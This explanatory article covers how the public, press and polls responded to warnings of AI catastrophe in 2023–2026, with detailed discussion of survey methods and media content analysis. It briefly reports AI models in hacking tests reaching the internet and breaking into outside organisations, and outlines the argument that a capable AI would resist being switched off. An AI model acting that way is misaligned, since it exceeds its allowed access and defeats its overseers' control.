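# How the Public Responds to Warnings of AI Catastrophe: Ridicule, Alarm and Status in Media Coverage and Surveys

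## What warnings are at issue, and how are reactions to them measured?

Warnings of AI catastrophe are public statements that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill or disempower much or all of humanity. Novelists and film-makers had told such stories for decades, and a small group of researchers had seriously debated them. The idea reached a mass audience in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Those now giving these warnings include computer scientists who helped to invent the technology, heads of the companies that sell it, and politicians such as the US senator Bernie Sanders. Others have responded with jokes, lurid headlines, or suspicion that the person giving the warning wants attention, investors or customers. Researchers study how these responses affect public belief and action mostly through opinion polls, content analysis and survey experiments,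 and only the experiments give direct evidence of cause.

### Catastrophic and existential risk

A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm to a large part of humanity. Writers set the threshold differently, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and experienced forecasters, put it at the death of more than a tenth of all people within five years. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects, for instance under a worldwide tyranny that never ends. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be catastrophic but not existential if the survivors could rebuild.

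In public debate, "catastrophic" often describes harm much less severe than human extinction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), head of Claude developer Anthropic, writes of the "catastrophic damage" that a swarm of AI programs could do. His example is a takeover of the internet that might cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A survey respondent who hears only "catastrophe" may picture that kind of damage or human extinction.

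People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe describe two main routes. The first is misuse, in which a person or a state uses an AI system to design a pathogen or to attack power grids and hospitals. The second is loss of control. The argument for it starts from the alignment problem, which is that no one can yet guarantee that a trained AI system will pursue the goals its makers intended. A sufficiently capable system could take over AI research and build better versions of itself (recursive self-improvement) faster than people could check the results. Because money, computing power and access to infrastructure help with almost any goal, such a system would have reason to acquire them and to prevent people from switching it off. If its abilities exceeded theirs, they would fail to stop it.

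Critics dispute every step. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) read 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found many bold claims with little support. Some critics also argue that talk of extinction draws concern and regulation away from AI's present harms, such as the market power of large technology companies or the policing of vulnerable groups. Researchers call this the distraction hypothesis.

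Bareis and colleagues also explain why the usual way of calculating risk, multiplying the size of a loss by its probability, fails for extinction. There are no past cases from which to estimate a probability, so a figure such as "10% within a decade" is somebody's judgement. It is also a judgement about what people will do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to treating AI as a roll of dice with fixed odds, because developers and governments can change them. A survey respondent may answer "5%" rather than "30%" because they assume that governments will step in.

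### The warnings that reached the mass public

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter proposing a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In it, the institute asked whether people should build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Two months later the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco gathered signatures for a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the head of OpenAI, Sam Altman. That September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning to the European Parliament.

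In 2025, people warning of AI catastrophe published longer works. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario with two endings, one in which AI exterminates humanity. In September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title states its thesis.

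In July 2026 the public heard of actual incidents. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that models in a test of hacking skill had found a way onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nine days later Anthropic reported that its own models had entered the systems of three organisations during similar tests. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that this involved six of 141,006 test runs, the earliest in April. Between the two disclosures, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help "deliberately pace" AI development (O'Neill and Ghaffary, *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

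On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Both men added that current models pose no threat of extinction. Coxon told CNN that he feared a system able to improve itself faster than people could supervise it, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that his post reached more than 100 million people overnight, while International Business Times reports tens of millions of views. Neither figure measures how many people read past the first line.

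Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. He dismissed the 2023 pause proposal as premature, since researchers could learn little about the danger from the models of that time, and argued that companies should now slow the growth of their models' abilities. He asked for outside evaluators in each company, then for coordination among democratic countries, and then with the rest of the world.

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and a supervising board committee. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as self-regulation in response to that summer's safety failures. IANS's *Trump, tech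 giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes the signatories as acknowledging that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". In November Amodei went further by outlining such a law, with limits on the speed of self-improvement, though he still rejected a halt as infeasible and undesirable.

### Framing, ridicule, dramatised alarm and status-seeking

Framing means presenting an issue so that some aspects stand out and suggest a particular judgement. Anthropic described its July incidents as closer to an "operational failure", while the headline of O'Neill and Ghaffary's report described the models as having "hacked" three organisations. Both descriptions fit the facts, but the first draws attention to a badly configured test and the second to the models.

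Ridicule treats a warning, or the person who gives it, as laughable through jokes, open mockery or labels. The most common label is "doomer". In a January 2026 essay, Amodei urged readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant, among other things, a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi called the term a slur that lowers the standing of anyone more worried than Amodei. By September, Amodei was listing "doomerism" among the accusations made against Anthropic's own warnings.

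Dramatised alarm presents a risk through vivid, extreme or fictional images of disaster. Elon Musk gave an early example in 2014, when he said that humanity risked "summoning a demon". A warning can be just as frightening without such images. Hubinger, for example, stated his estimate as a percentage.

Status-seeking means giving or repeating a warning partly to gain prestige, attention or commercial advantage. Fortune notes that sceptics see companies' talk of danger as a way to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon anticipated this criticism by insisting that his post was no "marketing stunt". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) discusses Amodei's essay alongside Anthropic's planned share sale and its claim of a $30 trillion market, but grants for the sake of argument that the concern is genuine.

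The motive behind a warning, unlike a joke or a mention of a demon, can't be observed directly in the text. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus, which Basu describes, warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Companies routinely list risks in a prospectus for legal reasons, so the document doesn't establish why Anthropic included the warning. Researchers can more easily measure whether the public suspects status-seeking than whether the suspicion is correct.

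### Opinion polls

Pollsters question hundreds or thousands of people to estimate what a whole population thinks. The estimate depends first on how they find these people. For a probability sample, pollsters select people at random from the whole population, by calling random telephone numbers or sending letters to random addresses. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys, often for small payments.

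*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) uses only probability samples because opt-in polls can greatly overstate rare views. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when the Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, only 3% did. Careless or joking respondents inflate rare and extreme answers, which could matter a good deal in surveys about human extinction. Online surveys can still use probability samples, since several good panels recruit members by post and then question them over the internet.

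Even a perfect random sample differs from the population by chance, and the margin of error is the most it is likely to differ. For a share *p* among *n* respondents, the margin is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the sample's share will be off by more than that only one time in twenty. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026. For a share near one half, the formula gives a margin of 2.7 percentage points, and the pollsters reported 3.

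Comparisons between polls are less certain, because both polls have sampling error. The share of respondents who thought AI was having a negative effect on society had risen from 36% in August to 39%, but chance alone could produce a gap of almost 4 points if the August sample was of similar size. The margin of error also leaves out all other sources of error, such as some people refusing to take part and the wording of the question. Whether the question offers a middle option matters too, since 37% of respondents chose it when Pew offered one in 2026.

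A single poll shows how many people hold a view at one moment. Pollsters can also ask respondents to guess what others think, to detect pluralistic ignorance, a state in which most people hold a view but wrongly believe most others do not. It is harder to establish what causes views to change. Between the August and September polls Coxon resigned and Amodei published, but Americans were also arguing about jobs, noisy data centres and the coming elections. Comparing people who followed the warnings with people who did not doesn't help much either, since those who were already worried may be more likely to follow such news.

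### Survey experiments

A survey experiment removes that difficulty by randomly assigning respondents to groups and showing each group a different text. To study ridicule, for example, a researcher might give one group a news report of Coxon's resignation, a second group the same report with a mocking comment from a rival executive, and a control group an unrelated article of equal length. Everyone then answers the same questions. Because assignment is random, the groups are similar on average in age, politics and prior worry, and also in traits that nobody measured. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the researcher can attribute the difference to the text.

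Researchers express that difference as an effect size. For a yes-or-no question it is a gap in percentage points. For a rating scale they often divide the gap between two group averages by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual answers:

*d* = (average with the text − average in the control group) / standard deviation

Suppose 1,000 people read the warning and rate their worry at an average of 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, while a control group of 1,000 averages 4.3, and the standard deviation is 1.5. Then *d* is 0.2, which psychologists by convention call small. The average reader of the warning is more worried than about 58% of the control group, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. Chance would very rarely produce such a gap in groups of this size, so the result is "statistically significant" even though the effect is small.

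Researchers can measure the effect of hearing a warning at all by comparing people who read it with people who read an unrelated article, and the effect of mockery by comparing people who read a plain report of the warning with people who read a mocking one. Experiments on fear appeals, which are messages that try to change behaviour by showing a threat, often also vary efficacy, the reader's belief that a remedy works and that they can carry it out.

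An experiment shows cause and effect only for the text people read and the conditions in which they read it. Respondents must look at an article that many would have scrolled past, and they usually answer minutes later, before the effect has had time to fade. Many have also already seen similar warnings. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news of AI companies' calls for a slowdown, so an experiment run that month would have measured the effect of repeating a familiar message. Random assignment makes the groups comparable even in an opt-in panel, but it does not make the volunteers typical of the country.

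### Content analysis

Content analysis is the systematic coding of texts or images to count what they contain. Coders follow a codebook, which lists categories and rules for applying them. The rules must cover ambiguous cases. Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) quotes a security executive, Katie Moussouris, who likened AI models to "the world's cleverest octopus escape artists", and an engineer, Matt Suiche, who thought that technology already widely available could have done the same. Whether coders count this as dramatised alarm depends on whether they judge the headline, the single sentence or the whole article, and on whether they attribute a source's simile to the journalist.

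At least two people therefore code the same texts independently, and the researcher checks how often they agree. Raw agreement overstates their reliability when a category is rare. If two coders each mark 10 of 100 articles as dramatised, with only 5 in common, they agree on 90 articles, but they would have agreed on about 82 if each had marked 10 at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here that is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Many researchers want a kappa of about 0.8 before they trust a category.

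To analyze tens of thousands of articles, researchers use computer programs such as topic models. A topic model looks for groups of words, called topics, that tend to occur in the same documents, and treats each document as a mixture of topics. It might find that "extinction", "Hinton" and "nuclear" cluster together. The researcher chooses how many topics the program should look for, then reads examples and names each topic. Topic models work well for tracking how much coverage a subject gets, but they are poor at detecting ridicule because a sarcastic column about extinction uses much the same words as an earnest one.

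The search terms used to gather texts limit what a study can find. Bareis and colleagues began with 233 database entries, found with phrases such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI", and cut them to 81, with at least two readers for each paper. The same search would miss a newspaper column ridiculing killer robots that contains none of those phrases.

Content analysis describes what journalists published but doesn't show what readers noticed or believed. Even if alarming articles and public worry in polls rise in the same months, the articles may not have caused the worry, because journalists also write about what already worries their readers, and an event such as the July break-ins can increase both.

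## How many people fear an AI catastrophe, and how much depends on the question asked?

In the autumn of 2026, pollsters got very different figures for how many Americans fear that AI could end humanity. Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll released on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Two weeks earlier, a poll for Politico by the London firm Public First found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of this, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). In October, an Ipsos poll for ABC News and The Washington Post found that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to ABC's account of the poll, carried by The Pulse of NH as *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

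Other pollsters asked about the subject less directly. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll for the magazine The Argument in which 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that in September most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% said AI was developing too fast.

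| Poll | Dates (2026) and sample | Question (pollster's exact words in quotation marks) | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | Released 30 September; US adults, by telephone | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | Very concerned 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% | Quinnipiac; wording from Roser |
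| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September; 2,064 US adults, online | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26%, all other answers 37% | The Express Tribune |
| Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post | 9–13 October; 2,545 US adults on a randomly recruited panel | How great a risk of human extinction the growth of AI creates | High risk 33%, all other answers 67% | The Pulse of NH |
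| The Argument | 29 May–3 June; 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | Likely 27% | Jain |
| YouGov for CBS News | 16–18 September; 2,051 US adults | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | A majority worried | CBS News |
| Ipsos for Reuters | Four days to 20 September; 1,277 US adults, online | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm | Not far enough 73% | The Straits Times |
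| AP-NORC | Released 8 October; US adults | Whether AI is developing too fast | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% | Los Angeles Times |

Sampling error explains very little of the spread. The margin of error is 2.2 points for the Politico poll and at most 2.8 for the ABC one, while the highest figure for a threat to humanity's survival is 40 points above the ABC figure. Answers to the same question also vary less between countries than answers to different questions vary within the United States. Public First put the same questions to more than 2,000 adults in each of six countries (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain), and the share who saw at least a moderate risk ranged only from 55% to 65%, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026).

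### From "73% are concerned" to "73% believe it"

Roser quotes Quinnipiac's question about concern exactly, then restates the result as showing that most Americans (73%) "believe there is a risk" that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Many readers will make the same inference, and some will take the 73% as people who expect a catastrophe. But concern depends on both how likely an outcome seems and how bad it would be. A respondent may be "very concerned" about extinction because it seems probable, or because it would be terrible, however improbable. One commenter objected to a similar question on these grounds in a forum discussion of an earlier poll, *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*.

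A respondent who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% and one who puts it at 40% can both honestly say they are very concerned. Another who puts it at 40% but feels that nobody can do anything about it may say "not so concerned". Quinnipiac's wording also contains two hedges ("could potentially"), which make it easy to agree without committing to any particular chance.

Other polls allow a rough check on treating concern as belief. If belief means accepting that the risk is above zero, 73% is probably too low. In France, only 6.3% of the 2,094 adults Public First surveyed ruled out all danger, according to Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité*. Up to 94% could therefore accept that there is some risk, though that figure includes people with no opinion. But 73% is much too high if belief means thinking the catastrophe likely or the risk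 large. In Public First's American poll, 37% called the risk "significant" or destruction "almost certain", compared with 33% in the ABC poll and 27% in Jain's. Quinnipiac's "very concerned" group is of similar size, at 38%, although nobody has shown that these are the same sort of people.

The same drift occurs in headlines. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 Americans for Yahoo how likely various futures were, and 53% said it was somewhat or very likely that AI "will destroy humanity". The headline of Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) was that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day, which turns "somewhat likely" into a prediction. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) starts from the same 53% and asks why people who believe this have not changed their lives. Part of the answer may be that many of them never held so strong a belief.

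YouGov tried a third wording in Britain two days after Coxon's resignation. *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human…* (2026) asked whether that possibility was a realistic or an unrealistic prospect. The question is about plausibility, which is closer than fear to what readers of such polls want to know. Still, someone who puts the chance at one in fifty could reasonably call the prospect realistic, since people insure their houses against much rarer events.

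### Vague words, missing middles and agreeable respondents

Asking about risk instead of concern removes one ambiguity but introduces another, because respondents decide for themselves how large a "moderate" risk is. Someone who thinks AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone may call that risk moderate because of the stakes, or low because 1% is a small number. Including the 26% of Americans who chose "moderate" raises the share who see a risk from just over a third to a majority. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) used the larger total and reported that more than half believe AI could "wipe out humanity".

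ABC News reported only the share of respondents who chose the top answer, "high risk", which was 33% for extinction. If the question had a scale like the ones about AI's benefits, that figure leaves out people who saw some risk but not a high one. This group could be large. When asked whether AI would make people more productive, 20% saw a big chance and 38% saw little or no chance, so about 42% gave an answer in between or none. Ipsos also asked about extinction alongside hacking, which 73% rated a high risk, and lost jobs, which 65% did. Extinction may have seemed less likely next to things that are already happening than it would have by itself, though only an experiment that varied the order could show this.

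How a poll treats undecided people changes its results even more visibly. In the ABC poll, 57% said that AI was bad for society and 42% that it was good, so almost everyone chose a side. Three weeks earlier, in the Reuters/Ipsos poll that The Straits Times reported, 39% saw a negative impact, 11% saw a positive one, and the other half were unsure or didn't answer. The questions differed, but the share of Americans with a good opinion of AI probably didn't almost quadruple in three weeks. More likely, people without a settled view split both ways when pushed, and more of them chose the favourable side than one might expect. Quinnipiac's scale of concern has no middle option either, so a mildly uneasy person must choose between "somewhat concerned" and "not so concerned", and 35% chose the former.

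Some respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, which survey researchers call acquiescence. The Yahoo poll appears to show this clearly: 61% of respondents thought it likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence", and 63% thought it likely that AI would become "so intellectually advanced" that humans could not control it. The two shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of the sample must have rated both as likely. A few may have reasoned that a machine no cleverer than people could still escape their control, but most were probably agreeing with each statement because it sounded plausible. This would help explain why 53% called the destruction of humanity likely in that poll, while only 27% called extinction likely in Jain's, seven months later. Acquiescence probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the Yahoo poll sampled all adults and asked about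 destruction, while Jain's sampled registered voters and asked about extinction.

How pollsters recruit respondents matters most for the extreme answers. YouGov questions an opt-in panel, while Ipsos used a randomly recruited one for ABC. Journalists described the Politico and Reuters polls only as online, which could mean either. For that reason, the 17% of Americans who told Public First that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity is a somewhat suspect figure. Those respondents are more pessimistic than Hubinger, whose estimate of "more than 10%" had alarmed the press a few days earlier, and the share giving that answer averaged 12% across the six countries. But the 37% in the same poll who saw a significant risk or worse is only four points above the 33% in ABC's random sample who saw a high one. In the middle of the scale, wording seems to have mattered more than recruitment.

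Respondents may also picture different catastrophes. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52% named people using AI to harm humanity and 33% named autonomous AI agents. A CBS poll found the same order. People who fear an engineered pathogen and people who fear a runaway machine both count as concerned about human survival, but a warning about self-improving AI addresses only the second fear. The phrase "human control" can also bring different things to mind. About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. One of them, a Minnesota truck driver, brought up the film *Terminator*, but his main worry about AI was losing his job.

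### The trend since 2023

Only a question with unchanged wording can show a trend, and few questions about AI and extinction have been in use for long. YouGov has the best series. In its *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI…* (2023), 1,989 American adults answered a question about AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth". The published shares are 18%, 25%, 24%, 23% and 11%. If these follow YouGov's usual order, from "very concerned" down to "not sure", 43% were concerned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that by September 2026 concern had risen from 42% to 61% among liberals, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. National concern must have risen unless moderates became much less concerned, and nothing in the other polls suggests that they did.

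In May 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten civilization, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). That figure can't be meaningfully compared with Politico's 63% in 2026, because the questions differ too much. Saying that AI could threaten civilization is a weaker claim than saying it poses a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

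Surveys of general attitudes toward AI cover a longer period, and those attitudes did not move steadily in one direction. In 2021, 37% of Americans told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In June 2026, 52% did. Two readings five years apart can't show that concern was "rising steadily", as SmarterArticles describes it, and the whole increase could have come before the first extinction warnings of 2023. Roser adds that Pew changed its introduction between the two polls. In 2021 it explained what AI programs do and spoke of "artificial intelligence computer programs". Gallup (2026), which polls with Bentley University, found that attitudes toward AI improved for two years and then worsened in its May 2026 survey.

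Quinnipiac's question on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives shows the same shift. The share expecting more harm reached 55% in March 2026, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The trend tables in Quinnipiac (2026) show how such a rise can happen in the case of education. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good there rose from 54% to 64%, while the share expecting more good fell from 32% to 27% and the share without an opinion fell from 15% to 9%. About half of the rise in pessimism was therefore matched by a fall in optimism and the rest by a fall in indecision, though totals can't show how individuals changed their minds.

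Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, read the six-country results as a typical technology panic. He noted that in every country but Spain, a third or more of respondents had seldom or never used AI. According to Digi24, he predicted that fear will fade as people gain experience with AI. The American trend so far counts against this. Quinnipiac's pollsters said their March findings showed that Americans' use of AI had increased while their views of it had soured. Younger adults are also gloomier than older ones, with 65% of those under 30 calling AI bad for society in the ABC poll, against 53% of those aged 40 and over. Frequent users may still be more relaxed than other people their age.

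### Before and after the warnings of September 2026

Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei gave their warnings between 8 and 12 September, and President Trump called the extinction risk a hoax on the 14th. People polled in the second half of the month could therefore have heard both the warnings and Trump's dismissal. SmarterArticles asserts that the week "did move the numbers", but its only evidence is Politico's poll of 13–15 September, and it gives no earlier result for the same question.

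Quinnipiac asked its harm-or-good question in both March and September, so the results can be compared directly. In March, 55% of 1,397 adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to Quinnipiac (2026). In September, 53% did. If the September sample was of similar size, each poll has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, and the margin for the difference between them is √(2.6² + 2.6²), or about 3.7 points. The true change was probably between a fall of 6 points and a rise of 2, so a surge in general pessimism about AI would have shown up.

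The share of Reuters/Ipsos respondents who saw a negative impact on society rose from 36% to 39%, the highest since the question began in March, but this rise was also small enough to be chance. The two results are compatible with each other and with almost no change. The questions also differ, since Quinnipiac's spans six months and concerns the respondent's own daily life, while Reuters' spans a single month and concerns society.

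Quinnipiac asked about daily life, while the warnings concerned extinction, so the flat trend in its results is weak evidence that the warnings had no effect. A person may become convinced that AI could kill everyone within ten years and still expect it to help with email tomorrow.

YouGov's polls come closer to the subject, but their wording changed between surveys. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41% of Americans surveyed between 18 February and 1 March 2026 were very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. In September, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned that AI would do so. If moderates fell between those two groups, national concern was well above 41%. Anyone who fears that AI will end humanity also fears that a technology will, so the September figure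 should have been no higher if opinion had not changed. The gap therefore suggests that concern rose during 2026, though "AI" may simply bring to mind a danger that "a technology" does not. Even a real rise can't be attributed to the September warnings, because the July break-ins at Hugging Face and other organisations happened in the same interval.

The share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast shows no sign of a jump. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% said so in an Economist/YouGov poll in May. AP-NORC's figure in October was 64%. Different pollsters ran the two surveys, so the lower figure isn't evidence of a fall, but most Americans evidently held this view before company heads began to share it.

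Pollsters have been more confident. Priya Minhas of the British firm Opinium told LBC, a British radio station, that the wider conversation about AI was "cutting through" and changing attitudes. Her evidence, in LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, consists of people's own accounts of whether the warnings had affected them. Respondents are poor judges of this. Someone who was already cooling toward AI for another reason, such as worry about their job, may attribute the change to a famous warning when a pollster mentions one.

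### Stop, slow down or continue

Most people who have an opinion want AI development to slow down, and far fewer want it to stop. The share who give each answer depends on which choices the pollster offers.

Quinnipiac offered four options. In its poll, 30% of Americans chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, 47% chose to slow down, and the remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion. Public First offered only a pause or continued development, and in the United States 48% chose the pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% didn't know. That question had no option for people who want caution but not a halt. Presumably some people who favor slowing down chose the pause, while others chose to continue or said they didn't know. Public First's options also included arguments. The pause statement said AI is already "good enough", and the statement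 for continuing promised "significant benefits", so respondents may have been reacting to the policy or to the argument.

The pattern was similar in the other five countries. Support for a pause was highest in Britain at 51% and lowest in Germany at 45%, while between 31% and 40% in each of the six countries preferred to continue. In its British poll, Opinium found that 37% wanted to pause the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards are in place and 18% wanted to stop development altogether. Quinnipiac's 30% for stopping "until" an evaluation is closer to Opinium's pause than to its full stop, so a headline saying that a third of the country wants to "stop AI" would be wrong. This fits with CBS's finding that very few Americans want AI development to end.

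In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said that slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. The 55% is lower than Quinnipiac's combined 77% for slowing or stopping, but about a third of Reuters' respondents were unsure or gave no answer. Among those who took a side, 81% favoured a slowdown.

Slowing AI was popular well before its makers proposed it. The *AI Polling Memo* (2026), compiled by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants stricter regulation, cites an August 2023 YouGov poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute in which 72% of voters preferred to slow AI down. It also cites a March 2026 Ipsos poll in which 66% of Americans agreed that development needs to slow. An advocacy group has reason to pick the most favourable polls, and the two questions differed. Even so, the figures make it hard to argue that Amodei or Altman created the public's wish for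 a slower pace in September 2026.

It is less clear what people would give up for AI safety. 86% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they support independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development", but this is a weak test of their support because most respondents want slower development anyway. In a Reuters poll, 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, which 23% preferred. When Public First asked about falling behind, the majority shrank or disappeared. In Britain and Canada, about 53% would accept their country lagging if its AI is safer. In France, 42.6% would accept this and 40.2% would rather keep up, even if that meant taking risks. Clubic reports that half of French men chose to keep up, compared with 31% of women. None of these questions mentioned higher prices, lost jobs or a worse chatbot, so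 they measure policy preferences without testing what respondents would personally give up.

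## How do news media portray catastrophic AI risk?

Most news stories about AI deal with products, companies, jobs, elections or privacy, and few mention human extinction. In the broadest count, which covered English-language articles from 2022 to 2024, about 7% of the stories that reported any harm from AI reported an existential risk. Critics of the press still remember 2023 as a year of doomsday panic, and they can point to magazine covers, lurid headlines and widely read articles. Both accounts can be true, because article counts give a short item on an inside page the same weight as a cover story.

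### How often journalists mention extinction

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, counted the harms of AI described in news articles. They used GDELT, a database of online news from around the world, to find articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 that contained any of 41 AI-related terms. They kept only articles from national outlets whose political leaning an independent website had rated, which left 163,314. Paywalls and dead links blocked most of these, so they could download only 42,853. OpenAI's model GPT-4o picked out the articles that described some effect of AI and summarised the negative effects in each. This yielded a list of 47,731 harms from 16,312 articles in 27 countries.

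Two authors sorted 1,060 of these harms by hand and agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. GPT-4o sorted the rest and agreed with the human coders much less. Its F1 score, which combines the share of relevant items it found with the share of its labels that were correct, averaged 0.60 across the categories, where 1 is perfect. The paper therefore reports only the six of its twelve categories in which GPT-4o found at least 70% of the cases the human coders had marked.

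About half of the articles (50.6%) reported a harm to society, such as lost jobs or election misinformation, and 32.9% reported a legal or rights-related harm, such as a breach of privacy. Cognitive harms, such as over-reliance on AI, appeared in 14.2%, unsafe content in 8.3%, existential risk in 7.2% and environmental damage in 1.9%. An article could report several kinds of harm, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Existential risk ranked fifth of these six categories, but its rank among all twelve is unknown because the program recognised the other six too poorly to include them.

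The 7.2% amounts to about 1,180 articles, or a little under 3% of the 42,853 AI articles that the researchers downloaded. The second percentage better indicates how often a reader of AI news meets the subject. Both are rough. The existential category includes claims that AI could end the human race, but also loss of control that leads to war or cyber conflict, so some of these articles concern catastrophes that people would survive. In a few categories, 35% to 40% of GPT-4o's labels were wrong by the human coders' standard, though many of the mistakes were near misses. The sample also excludes paywalled newspapers and articles in languages other than English.

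*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the same team's other study, reports a much higher figure. It drew 12,385 articles on AI harms from the same database and the same months, this time from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. GPT-4o sorted the harms accurately into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier classifications, with an F1 score of 0.90 on 300 hand-sorted harms. One-fifth of the American articles reported a harm in the domain "AI system safety, failures and limitations". But that domain covers a chatbot whose safeguards break easily as well as a machine that escapes human control, so the 20% does not measure how often journalists wrote about extinction. The two studies also cannot confirm each other, because they share much of their source material.

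Before ChatGPT, leading American newspapers rarely mentioned the risk of human extinction from AI. For *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), three graduate students coded 40 features of 208 articles published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Their agreement generally exceeded 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and 9% mentioned an unforeseen or runaway risk of any kind.

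Vicsek and her co-authors describe this coverage as cautious rather than hyped, but the caution was mostly doubt about whether AI worked, not a warning that it would overpower its makers. AI's shortcomings were the drawback mentioned most often, appearing in 53% of the articles. *The New York Times*, for example, presented IBM's Watson system as a case of "technological hype and hubris".

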